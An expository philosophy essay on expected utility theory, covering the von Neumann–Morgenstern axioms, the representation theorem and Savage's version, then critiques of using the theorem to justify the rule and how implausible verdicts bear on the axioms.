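# When an implausible verdict counts against the axioms of expected utility theory

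## Expected utility, its axioms and the theorem that connects them

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when one does not know what will come of each option. The agent assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome, weights each utility by the outcome's probability, and takes the option with the highest total. Economists have long used the theory to predict what people do. Philosophers mostly treat it as a normative theory of what people ought to do, which is how this report treats it. It is the orthodox view, yet it sometimes demands a choice that hardly anyone would want to make. To judge such a case, one has to know what the theory assumes, and the best place to look is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It derives the rule from a few conditions on preference.

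### Prospects, utilities and the rule

A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with the probability of each. Decision theorists also call it a lottery, even where nobody is gambling. An agent prefers one prospect to another when she takes it to be the more desirable or choiceworthy of the two, which is roughly how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the word. If a prospect A yields outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, and u is the function that assigns utilities, then the expected utility of A is

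EU(A) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walk when it might rain. The walker can take an umbrella, which is a nuisance to carry, or leave it at home and risk getting soaked.

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
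| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 4 |

The rule favours the umbrella. If we keep the walker's order of the three outcomes but change the numbers to 2 for wet, 4 for encumbered and 8 for free, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the rule now favours leaving it. Utilities therefore have to carry more information than a ranking of outcomes, and anyone who wants to use the rule must explain what that information is and where it comes from.

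The rule of maximizing expected utility is much older than the axioms, and for most of its history nobody had a good account of why to follow it. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces the rule to Blaise Pascal, who proposed in 1654 that players who break off a game early should divide the stakes according to each player's expected winnings. Pascal's version averages money, which makes no allowance for how much the agent already has. It also assigns infinite value to some gambles, such as a lottery that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8 and so on. Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, and Gabriel Cramer independently, replaced money with the satisfaction it brings, which grows more slowly the richer one is. Bernoulli took the utility of a person's total wealth to be its logarithm. He remarked that paying 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 or nothing may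 be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper. With logarithmic utility, the purchase raises expected utility only for someone who owns more than 49,500 ducats.

Bernoulli's rule assumes that everybody gets the same satisfaction from the same wealth, and it applies only when outcomes are sums of money. The obvious fix is to give each agent her own utility function over whatever outcomes she faces. People cannot find these utilities by introspection, but von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive them from preferences alone. They had already used the expected-utility rule, without much reflection, in their work on games. According to Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, the axiomatic treatment came in a mathematical appendix to the 1947 edition of their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and it only provided a foundation for a rule that had long been familiar.

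### The four axioms

A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B means that she strictly prefers A, and A ~ B means that she is indifferent. The mixture pA + (1 − p)B yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The prospects in a mixture may be final outcomes or other lotteries. The axioms are as follows.

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both, which is indifference).
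- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, there is a probability p strictly between 0 and 1 such that pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.
- Independence: for any A, B and C, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

Completeness, which requires an agent to be able to compare any two options, seems harmless for investment portfolios but much less so for options that are unlike one another, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, which gives this example, whether an agent must be able to compare them depends on what preference is. If preferring an option means choosing it, completeness holds automatically, because the agent has to choose something. But if preference is a judgement about which option is better,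 the agent may not have made one.

Doubts about transitivity tend to start from cases where different features stand out in different comparisons. A buyer might compare cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and C and A by looks, and end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The philosopher John Broome replies that how desirable a fully specified car is cannot depend on which car it is compared with.

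Continuity implies that, however bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it is worth accepting for a modest gain. Many people would refuse any gamble that risked death for an extra $10, yet they will cross a road to pick up a $10 note, even though crossing carries some small chance of death.

The idea behind independence is that a part common to two options cannot be a reason to favour either. Suppose you choose between A and B, and a coin toss then decides whether you get your choice or C. If the coin comes up tails, you get C whichever you chose, so C should not affect your choice. Critics attack this axiom most, and it took the longest to reach its present form. Mongin notes that the 1947 appendix did not contain it as a separate condition; it emerged gradually in the post-war literature.

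The continuity axiom should apply only when A is strictly better than B and B is strictly better than C. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalizes the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Li's continuity axiom also covers the case where B is exactly as good as A, and even then requires some mixture of A and C to be better than B. Independence rules this out, because mixing A with something worse always gives something worse than A. Taken literally, then, Li's axioms fit only an agent who is indifferent between all prospects. Machine checking doesn't prevent this problem, because it checks only the inferences and leaves the choice of axioms to the author.

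The theorem also needs an assumption that usually goes unlisted, which is that the agent treats a compound lottery (one with other lotteries among its prizes) as equivalent to the simple lottery one gets by multiplying out the probabilities. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives an example with four outcomes. The compound lottery offers a 1/2 chance of a lottery that gives the outcomes probabilities 1/3, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/6, a 1/4 chance of the first outcome outright, and a 1/4 chance of a lottery with probabilities 1/5, 0, 1/5 and 3/5. The first outcome's total probability is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/5 = 28/60, and the other three come to 5/60, 13/60 and 14/60.

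The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but one can dispute whether an agent must be indifferent between the two-stage draw and a one-stage draw with the same final chances. Mongin calls this requirement the principle of compound lotteries. He observes that most versions of the theory build it into the mathematics by defining a prospect as its list of final probabilities, so the principle never appears among the axioms. Agents may be unable or unwilling to treat the two draws as the same. A person who enjoys the suspense of a second draw, and would pay a little for it, rejects the principle without obviously rejecting any of the four axioms.

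### Building the utility function

The proof gives a method for measuring utility, which can be shown with just three outcomes. In an example again taken from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam.

Completeness means that every pair of destinations can be ranked, and transitivity means that the rankings don't run in a circle, so a finite list has a best and a worst outcome. Here the best is Cardiff and the worst is Amsterdam, so we set u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0. We can choose these two numbers freely, just as we can choose the numbers for freezing and boiling on a thermometer.

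Next, we offer the traveller a ticket T(p) that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and ask what value of p would make her indifferent between the ticket and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. By continuity, such a p exists. If she answers 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4.

This is a measurement only if it has one right answer, which requires that a ticket with a higher chance of Cardiff always be better. The *Game Theory* textbook adds this requirement, called monotonicity, as a separate axiom, which is unnecessary because Li derives it from the others. Suppose p is greater than q. Cardiff is better than Amsterdam, so by independence T(p), which mixes some Cardiff into Amsterdam, is better than Amsterdam alone. T(q) amounts to T(p) with probability q/p and Amsterdam otherwise, while T(p) amounts to T(p) with probability q/p and T(p) otherwise. These differ only in the remainder,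 where T(p) is better than Amsterdam, so by independence again, T(p) ≻ T(q).

One prospect involving all three cities gives a 1/2 chance of Bangkok, a 1/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and T(3/4), so by independence, replacing Bangkok with that ticket makes the prospect neither better nor worse. The result is a compound lottery, which the reduction assumption lets us treat as a simple one with a 1/4 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 5/8 chance of Cardiff. The prospect is therefore as good as T(5/8). Its expected utility is also 5/8, since 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 5/8.

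A rival prospect offers a 4/5 chance of Bangkok and a 1/5 chance of Amsterdam. The same substitution makes it exactly as good as T(3/5). Since 5/8 is more than 3/5, monotonicity ranks T(5/8) above T(3/5), and by transitivity the first prospect ranks above its rival. With more outcomes, one replaces each intermediate outcome in turn. According to the textbook, this takes at most m − 1 questions for m outcomes, the first of which asks for a plain ranking of them.

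The averaging followed from substitution and reduction, so the recipe didn't have to assume that a lottery is worth the average of its prizes. The traveller also never had to report how strongly she feels about Bangkok. On the scale from 0 to 1, a lottery's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome in the ticket that the agent finds just as good as the lottery.

The numbers at the two ends of the scale are a matter of convention. Had the traveller's scale run from 1 for Amsterdam to 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would have come out at 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. Mathematicians call u unique up to positive affine transformation. To see why no other function works, suppose that two functions on the same scale from 0 to 1 give Bangkok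 0.75 and 0.7 respectively. Both give T(3/4) a value of 0.75. The first function implies that the traveller is indifferent between that ticket and Bangkok, and the second implies that she prefers the ticket, so they cannot both represent her preferences.

Every permitted change of scale preserves the ratios between differences in utility, and these ratios resolve the umbrella puzzle. On the first set of numbers (0, 5, 10), being dry but encumbered lies halfway between the other two outcomes, so it is as good as a 1/2 chance of walking dry and free with a soaking otherwise. On the second set (2, 4, 8), it lies a third of the way from the worst outcome to the best, so it is as good as a 1/3 chance. Leaving the umbrella at home offers a 0.4 chance, which is too low for the first walker but high enough for the second. The two walkers rank the outcomes alike but differ in how much risk they would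 accept for the best one.

The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so one cannot compare two people's utilities without a further assumption. Two travellers may give identical answers to every question about the three cities even though one loves Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad of the three.

### The theorem in both directions

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all prospects A and B, A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). The theorem assumes reduction. Results of this kind are called representation theorems because they show that a function can represent a pattern of preferences.

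The recipe above proves the direction from the axioms to the utilities. The other direction is easier to prove. Numbers are always comparable, and "at least as great as" is transitive, so a ranking by expected utility is complete and transitive too. Continuity holds because a number strictly between two others is always some weighted average of them. For independence, take two of the lotteries in Li's paper, over three outcomes worth 10, 5 and 0. The first has probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and an expected utility of 8.5. The second has probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and an expected utility of 3.5. A mixture that gives the first with probability 0.6 and the second otherwise has final probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its expected utility is 6.5, which equals 0.6 × 8.5 + 0.4 × 3.5. Expected utility is linear in this way for every mixture. If A and B are each mixed with C in the same proportion,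 their expected utilities are multiplied by the same factor and have the same amount added, so their order doesn't change.

For the argument over implausible verdicts, the direction from the axioms to the utilities matters most, read in reverse. Since preferences that obey all the axioms always fit some utility function, a set of preferences that no utility function fits must break at least one axiom (or the reduction assumption). The *Game Theory* textbook has an example that is easy to turn to this use. Susan faces two choices over outcomes x, y and z, about whose desirability we know nothing:

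| Prospect | Probability of x | Probability of y | Probability of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose she prefers A to B. If some utility function fits her preferences, then 0.25u(y) + 0.75u(z) is greater than 0.2u(x) + 0.8u(z), and rearranging gives u(y) > 0.8u(x) + 0.2u(z). The left-hand side is the expected utility of D and the right-hand side that of C, so she must also prefer D to C. If she picks C instead, no utility function fits her preferences, whatever the outcomes are. Her preferences then violate independence. A is a 1/4 chance of D and B is a 1/4 chance of C, with z otherwise in both cases, so independence requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer D to C. The most famous counterexample to the theory, due to the French economist Maurice Allais, also involves preferences that violate independence.

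*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) also states the theorem as an equivalence, and adds that it justifies maximising expected utility as an objective. The equivalence alone does not justify this, because it relates two descriptions of a set of preferences without giving a reason to have preferences of that kind.

### Savage's version: preferences without given probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent chooses between lotteries with stated probabilities, but few real choices come with them. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar result in 1926, but without a full proof.

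Savage's basic items are states of the world, which the agent cannot control and is uncertain about, and outcomes, which she cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state. In Savage's example, which Buchak retells, a cook has to decide whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette. Breaking it is the act that yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined omelette if it is rotten. This description doesn't include the probability that the egg is rotten.

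Savage derives an agent's probabilities from her preferences between acts. If she would rather bet on event E than on event F for a prize she wants, Savage counts E as more likely for her than F. His axioms make these comparisons behave as probabilities should. One requires that her order of the bets stay the same when the prize changes. Another requires that her ranking of outcomes not depend on the state in which they occur. A more technical one ensures that states divide finely enough to determine exact probabilities. If her preferences satisfy all the axioms, there is exactly one probability function over events, together with a utility function unique up to positive affine transformation, such that she ranks acts by expected utility.

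The counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle, which concerns four acts of the following form.

| Act | If E happens | If E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

If the agent finds g at least as good as f, she must find g′ at least as good as f′. The two acts in each pair have the same outcome if E does not happen, so only the difference between X and Y can matter, and that difference is the same in both pairs.

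The sure-thing principle has the same motivation as independence, and people at the time often treated the two as one condition. Mongin insists that they are not mathematically equivalent. Independence compares mixtures with stated probabilities, while the sure-thing principle compares acts state by state and can be stated without probabilities.

To get this generality, Savage has to assume a very large set of acts. The agent must have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rational choice reports an objection from R. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes: if total bliss for everyone is one of the outcomes, then some act must bring it about in every state, including those in which a meteor has wiped out the human race. No agent could perform such an act, and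 it is unclear what it would mean to have a preference for or against it.

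## From the theorem to the rule, and the gap between them

The traveller who ranked Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam showed how to measure utilities by asking about lotteries. Many decision theorists have wanted the theorem to do a second job as well, which is to give people a reason to follow the rule. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, complains that the field has seldom kept measurement and justification apart, and thinks that this is one reason why Ramsey's early result is still poorly understood. As a justification, the theorem is the second premise of a short argument:

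1. One's preferences ought to obey the axioms.
2. Anyone whose preferences obey the axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility.
3. Therefore, one ought to maximize expected utility.

If premise 2 is Savage's theorem, the argument also implies that one's degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability, a view known as probabilism.

Premise 2 is mathematical, and critics of the theory have mostly attacked premise 1. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object instead that the argument is invalid. Even if both premises are true, they imply only that one ought to be *representable* as an expected-utility maximizer. One can be representable as a maximizer without being one, just as a cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller.

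In one of their examples, Jones has a glass of aged single malt whisky in front of him. Given what he believes and wants, drinking it has the highest expected utility of anything he could do. But he prefers to pour it down the sink, and does. As long as his other preferences fit with this one, the utility function of a puritan who disapproves of drink accounts for all of them. Jones therefore obeys every axiom, and the premises don't imply that he is irrational. Yet he has ignored the advice that first made the rule attractive, which was to do whatever best serves one's ends given one's beliefs.

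In Meacham and Weisberg's other example, Sherlock Holmes is an expected-utility maximizer until a blow to the head gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences, which they treat as dispositions to choose, stay the same. Holmes now wants Irene Adler to be in peril and is confident that a certain action would put her there, but he keeps choosing the one that keeps her safe. Applying the theorem to his choices would give us the probabilities and utilities he had before the blow, which no longer describe his state of mind.

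One might reply that nobody could be in Holmes's condition, because wanting something is partly a matter of being disposed to choose it. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this reply adds a premise about how beliefs, desires and preferences are connected. That premise isn't among the axioms and doesn't follow from the theorem.

### Representation Accuracy

Following the philosopher David Christensen, Meacham and Weisberg call the missing premise Representation Accuracy. It states that if an agent's preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility relative to a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to a change of scale, then those functions describe her actual degrees of belief and utilities. This premise makes the argument valid. If it is true, anyone who obeys the axioms actually maximizes expected utility, so if we ought to obey the axioms, we ought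 to maximize expected utility.

Meacham and Weisberg argue that the premise is either unjustified or trivial. Suppose first that it is an empirical claim about psychology. It concerns agents whose preferences obey all the axioms, but experiments have repeatedly found that people violate independence, and apparently transitivity too. We therefore have no observations of such agents, and their preferences might arise in several ways. An agent might have probabilistic beliefs but combine them with her desires by some other rule, or she might have no numerical degrees of belief at all. Meacham and Weisberg compare the claim that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires, which nobody has evidence for or against. Everyday experience suggests that people tend to choose what they want, but this supports only a loose connection between desire and preference, and Representation Accuracy requires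 an exact one.

Now suppose the premise is true by definition, because "utility" means whatever function the theorem delivers. Then anyone who obeys the axioms automatically maximizes expected utility, and anyone who breaks an axiom has no utilities to maximize. Since nobody could disobey the rule, it cannot guide anyone.

Utilities defined in this way may also have little to do with what people want. Meacham and Weisberg observe that many of us would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. With some ingenuity, one can find utilities that fit these choices, perhaps by supposing that the shopper gets enormous satisfaction from a good bargain. But if utility reflects every bias and habit, it is only what remains of preference after factoring out belief, and it is hard to see why anyone ought to maximize its expectation.

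### Other numbers that fit the same preferences

Representation Accuracy also faces a more mathematical problem, which the philosopher Lyle Zynda raised before Meacham and Weisberg wrote. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), he points out that preferences that obey the axioms can also be represented with degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability, if we change the rule for combining belief with utility.

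The walker in the umbrella example gives rain a probability of 0.6 and assigns utilities of 0 to being wet, 5 to being dry but encumbered and 10 to being dry and free. Suppose we replace each probability p with 9p + 1. Her belief in rain becomes 6.4 and her belief in no rain 4.6, while anything certain gets 10. The laws of probability require the numbers for rain and no rain to add up to the number for certainty, but they add up to 11. To evaluate an option, we multiply her belief in each event by the utility of the outcome, subtract that utility, and add the results. Taking the umbrella scores (6.4 × 5 − 5) + (4.6 × 5 − 5) = 45, and leaving it scores 0 + (4.6 × 10 − 10) = 36. These scores are nine times the expected utilities of 5 and 4. The same holds for any other option, so the two methods always give the same ranking.

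Perhaps the second set of numbers is only another notation for the same state of mind, a view Elliott takes in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, an undated draft. We normally measure length on a scale where the lengths of two parts add up to the length of the whole, but we could equally use one where they multiply, if we rewrote the laws of physics to match. Elliott holds that two decision theories express the same thing if we can translate beliefs and utilities separately from one to the other and always get the same preferences. Zynda's numbers meet this condition.

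Other representations don't pass it. Suppose a walker gives rain a probability of only 0.3, but outcomes in the rain have twice their original utility for her, and outcomes in dry weather have 4/7 of theirs. Taking the umbrella is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20/7 = 5 to her and leaving it is worth 0.7 × 40/7 = 4, as before. Her beliefs obey the laws of probability, and she would make all the same choices as the first walker, but she thinks that rain is unlikely. This is a real difference in psychology, and Elliott counts it as one. Savage's theorem yields 0.6 as the unique probability only because it assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. So even if Zynda's own example is just a matter of notation, preferences alone do not settle what an agent believes.

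Christensen tried to close the gap with a norm rather than a psychological claim. Under this norm, if you are more confident of B than of A, you ought to prefer staking a desirable prize on B. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this constrains only the order of your degrees of belief. For instance, replacing each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2 turns 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.5 and about −0.33. This preserves the order and so satisfies the norm, but the new numbers are not probabilities.

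One option Zynda's abstract leaves the defender of probabilism is to treat degrees of belief as purely qualitative, so that only their order is real. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. Nobody has to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but choosing between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one takes more thought. The natural explanation is that the gap in confidence is much larger in the first choice. Another of Zynda's options is to appeal to considerations such as simplicity to show that the probabilistic representation is the true one. That may work, but then part of the justification comes from those considerations.

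Utilities can be treated the same way as beliefs. Pettigrew (2014), in *Buchak on risk and rationality II*, gives an example, also derived from Zynda, in which the agent squares both her degrees of belief and her utilities before multiplying them. He concludes that a representation theorem presupposes a rule for combining the two, so it cannot determine which rule to use.

Holding the probabilities fixed shows what this means for utility. Suppose a walker wants the three outcomes with strengths of 1 for wet, 2 for encumbered and 3 for dry and free, but evaluates each option by the average of the *squares* of these numbers. Taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.2, so she leaves it. She obeys every axiom, because 1, 4 and 9 are valid utilities. But taking the umbrella would give her 2 units of what she wants, and leaving it gives her an average of only 0.6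 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8.

### Weakening the conclusion or finding another argument

The easiest response is to accept the weaker conclusion that one ought to choose *as if* one were maximizing expected utility, which does follow from the two premises. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up on justifying the rule, because acting as if one were an expected-utility maximizer amounts to obeying the axioms, which the first premise already required. They are right that the theorem then adds no justification, but it still shows people what they have committed themselves to by accepting transitivity and independence, which few can see when they accept the axioms one at a time.

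Other theorists deny that anything is missing, because they treat preference as fundamental and utilities as a convenient way of describing it. Thoma (2019), in the handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, calls this view constructivism and names Savage as an example. Thoma contrasts it with realism, on which utility is a psychological quantity such as strength of desire. For a constructivist, Jones cannot secretly have a whisky lover's utilities, because his utilities are just the ones that fit his preferences.

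On the constructivist view, nobody can follow "maximize expected utility" as advice. As Thoma explains, an agent who obeys the axioms has nothing further to do, and an agent who breaks them has no utility function to consult. Constructivists therefore tend to read the theory as a standard of coherence for preferences, whereas realists can read it as a theory of how to pursue one's ends. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, finds the constructivist picture unsatisfying because it turns a norm about what to prefer into a conceptual truth about what utilities are.

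A realist needs some other argument for the rule. The traditional one appeals to the long run. By the laws of large numbers, if one makes enough independent choices, the total utility one gets is very likely to be close to the sum of the expected utilities. Easwaran has two objections. First, a sequence of choices can be good overall and still contain bad ones, so a good sequence doesn't show that each choice in it is good. Second, no finite number of uncertain choices makes a good total certain, so one still has to explain why a high probability of a good total is better than, say, a guarantee against the worst total. The principle that the option more likely to turn out better is preferable can't explain this, because it conflicts with expected utility whenever a gamble will almost certainly bring a small benefit but carries a small risk of disaster.

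Pettigrew offers an argument that applies to a single choice. He claims that one ought to prefer whichever option one estimates to have more utility, and that one's estimate of any quantity ought to be its expected value. Together, these claims imply the rule. To support the first claim, he imagines someone who wants only wine, and as much of it as possible. If she estimates that the bottle on her left contains more than the one on her right, it would be irrational to choose the one on her right.

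The second claim rests on a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. For example, a bet might be worth 1 unit of utility if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Someone believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.4 that it will stay dry, but estimates the value of the bet at 0.7 instead of 0.4. Pettigrew also treats her degrees of belief as estimates of quantities that equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. He measures the inaccuracy of the estimates by adding up their squared errors.

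- If it rains, her errors are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4, and the squares add up to 0.81.
- If it stays dry, her errors are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, and the squares again add up to 0.81.

If all three of her numbers had been 0.5, the total would have been 0.75 in either case, so she could have been closer to the truth whatever the weather. De Finetti proved that estimates can be beaten in this way if they differ from one's expectations or rest on beliefs that violate the probability axioms, and that they can't be if they match expectations based on probabilistic beliefs.

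The theorem gives good support to the claim about estimates but none to the claim about preference. Suppose the wine lover can have a bottle that certainly contains 500 ml, or one that is equally likely to contain 1,020 ml or nothing. Her estimate for the second bottle should be 510 ml. If she takes the first, she need not be mistaken about quantities of wine; she may just dislike the risk of having none. Pettigrew, who is arguing against a rival rule that allows such attitudes to risk, can reply that utility includes everything she cares about. But then millilitres of wine were never her utilities, and the argument doesn't show how to derive her utilities from them.

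Easwaran takes probabilities and utilities as given and builds the rule up from a very restricted dominance principle, which requires a preference only in the clearest cases. He then adds pairs of options between which one ought to be indifferent. If one ought to prefer A to B and ought to be indifferent between B and C, then one ought to prefer A to C, so each new indifference extends the ranking.

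A fair coin toss illustrates how such a step can work. Option A gives 5 units of utility on heads and 3 on tails, and option B gives 2 on heads and 4 on tails. A is better on heads but worse on tails. But since heads and tails are equally likely, B should be exactly as good as an option that gives 4 on heads and 2 on tails. A gives more than that option on both heads and tails, so A is better than B.

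Swaps like this one leave many pairs of options unranked. Reaching expected utility also requires indifference to moving a unit of utility from one state to another equally likely state, so that a certain 5 is as good as an even chance of 4 or 6. Anyone who thinks that risk matters in itself will object to this step. Easwaran sees an advantage in being able to change a single step of his approach without starting again from the axioms. He shows that, with some natural assumptions, the method yields every preference that expected utility theory requires, and more. He does not assume completeness, so his ranking may leave life in the army and life in the priesthood unranked against each other.

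### Two readings of the rule

The phrase "maximize expected utility" thus covers two different rules. The *as-if reading* requires only that a person's preferences can be described as maximizing the expectation of some utility function. The *given-value reading* requires the person to maximize the expectation of a scale fixed beforehand. That scale could be money, the number of lives saved or, for a realist, strength of desire, as with the walker who squared her numbers.

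On the as-if reading, the rule permits exactly the preferences that the axioms permit, because the theorem holds in both directions (assuming, as before, that the agent treats compound lotteries as equivalent to simple ones). Anyone who rejects something the rule requires must therefore also reject an axiom.

On the given-value reading, one can keep every axiom and still reject the rule. Suppose that you can save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 billion, with nobody saved otherwise. If the given value is the number of lives saved, the rule favours the gamble, which saves 10,000 lives in expectation. Now consider an agent whose utility for saving n lives is

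u(n) = n/(n + 1,000,000).

| Option | Expected lives saved | Expected utility for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lives for certain | 1,000 | about 0.000999 |
| One-in-a-million chance of 10 billion lives | 10,000 | about 0.000001 |

She takes the sure option, which for her is about a thousand times better than the gamble. Because she ranks prospects by expected utility, she satisfies every axiom. Continuity, for example, requires some chance of saving 10 billion lives to be exactly as good to her as saving 1,000 for certain. A chance of roughly one in 1,000 meets that requirement.

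Her utility always rises with the number of lives saved, so she prefers saving more people to saving fewer. When the numbers are small, her utility rises almost in proportion to them, so she is willing to take some gambles. For example, she would choose an even chance of saving 300 people over saving 100 for certain, as would someone who maximized the expected number of lives saved.

Her utility never reaches 1, however many people she saves. Whether a utility function should have such a ceiling is disputed, but the example doesn't depend on having one. If utility were the square root of the number of lives saved, which has no upper limit, the sure option would be worth about 31.6 and the gamble only 0.1.

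A defender of maximizing expected lives saved may object that every life matters equally, so the ten-billionth life saved should count as much as the first. That may well be a good moral argument, but it concerns which utility function to have, and the axioms do not settle that. One can also accept the premise without the conclusion, because the equal value of lives does not by itself determine how much risk to take in saving them. Deriving the rule from the axioms requires the further premise that the utilities that represent a person's preferences should be proportional to lives saved. This premise plays the same role for lives that Representation Accuracy plays for desires.

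Bernoulli's pauper is in the same position with respect to money. If he holds a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing and sells it for 9,000, he fails to maximize his expected wealth. But he may be maximizing the expected logarithm of his wealth, in which case he violates no axiom.

Someone who always maximizes the expected number of lives saved also obeys the axioms, since the number of lives saved can serve as her utility function. The axioms, however, do not require her to follow that rule. A successful objection to an axiom would therefore also count against the rule, but an objection to the rule may leave every axiom intact.

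## Which premise an implausible verdict refutes

The four axioms of expected utility theory and the reduction of compound lotteries imply only that an agent maximizes the expectation of some utility function. They don't by themselves imply that an agent should give up the certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 billion. That verdict needs three more premises: that utility is proportional to the number of lives saved, that the chance really is one in a million, and that nothing else about the outcomes matters. Changing any one of these premises can reverse the verdict, so someone who finds it absurd cannot conclude from that alone that the theory is false.

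- Utilities: an agent whose utility levels off as the number of lives grows may prefer the sure option.
- Probabilities: if the chance is one in 20 million, the gamble saves only 500 lives in expectation.
- Outcomes: saving nobody may be worse if one could have saved 1,000 people for certain. If this makes the outcome as bad as 9,001 further deaths, the gamble is worth slightly less than 1,000 lives.

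If several premises together imply a wrong verdict, at least one of them is false, but we cannot tell which by logic alone. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. When an experiment in physics gives an unexpected result, the fault may lie in the hypothesis under test or in the assumptions behind the instruments. In *Duhemian Themes in Expected Utility Theory*, Mongin describes the general view behind the problem, epistemological holism, which holds that observations can test the statements of an empirical science only together.

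Mongin applies this to the Allais paradox, the best-known counterexample to the theory. In his paper on the paradox, he writes that, by itself, it "bears on the EU hypothesis as a whole". Blaming independence takes a further argument, which relies on the reduction of compound lotteries. Mongin also points out two smaller, easily missed premises. One is that people's choices match their preferences. The other is that they treat 100 million francs for certain as the same prospect as an 11% chance of 100 million together with an 89% chance of 100 million. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his collaborators have questioned the second premise based on their experiments.

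Most decision theorists have nevertheless kept reduction and blamed independence, although the economist Uzi Segal argued for keeping independence and blaming reduction. Mongin suspects they did so mainly because alternatives to expected utility are easier to develop mathematically if one keeps some form of reduction. That is a sensible reason to choose a research programme, but it isn't evidence that rationality requires reduction but not independence.

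### What it takes to test a norm

An unexpected result in physics shows that some assumption is false, but a choice that violates a norm may not, because the person may have made a mistake. When Allais produced choices that violated expected utility theory, its defenders could reply that the theory describes rational agents and that these choices were irrational.

Guala (1999), in *Economics and the Laboratory*, compares this reply to what the philosopher Imre Lakatos called monster-barring. Euler conjectured that for any polyhedron, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has 16, 24 and 12, which gives 4. Monster-barring can save the conjecture by declaring that the hollow cube isn't a real polyhedron, much as this reply can save expected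 utility theory by declaring that nobody who violates it is really rational.

The problem with this defence is that if "rational" just means obeying the axioms, calling the violators irrational only repeats that they violate the axioms. Oskar Morgenstern and the economist Yakov Amihud avoided this by counting a violation as irrational only for someone who has accepted the axioms. Irrationality is then a conflict between a person's choices and her own theory of how to choose. But as Allais replied, this leaves open which theory she ought to accept, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

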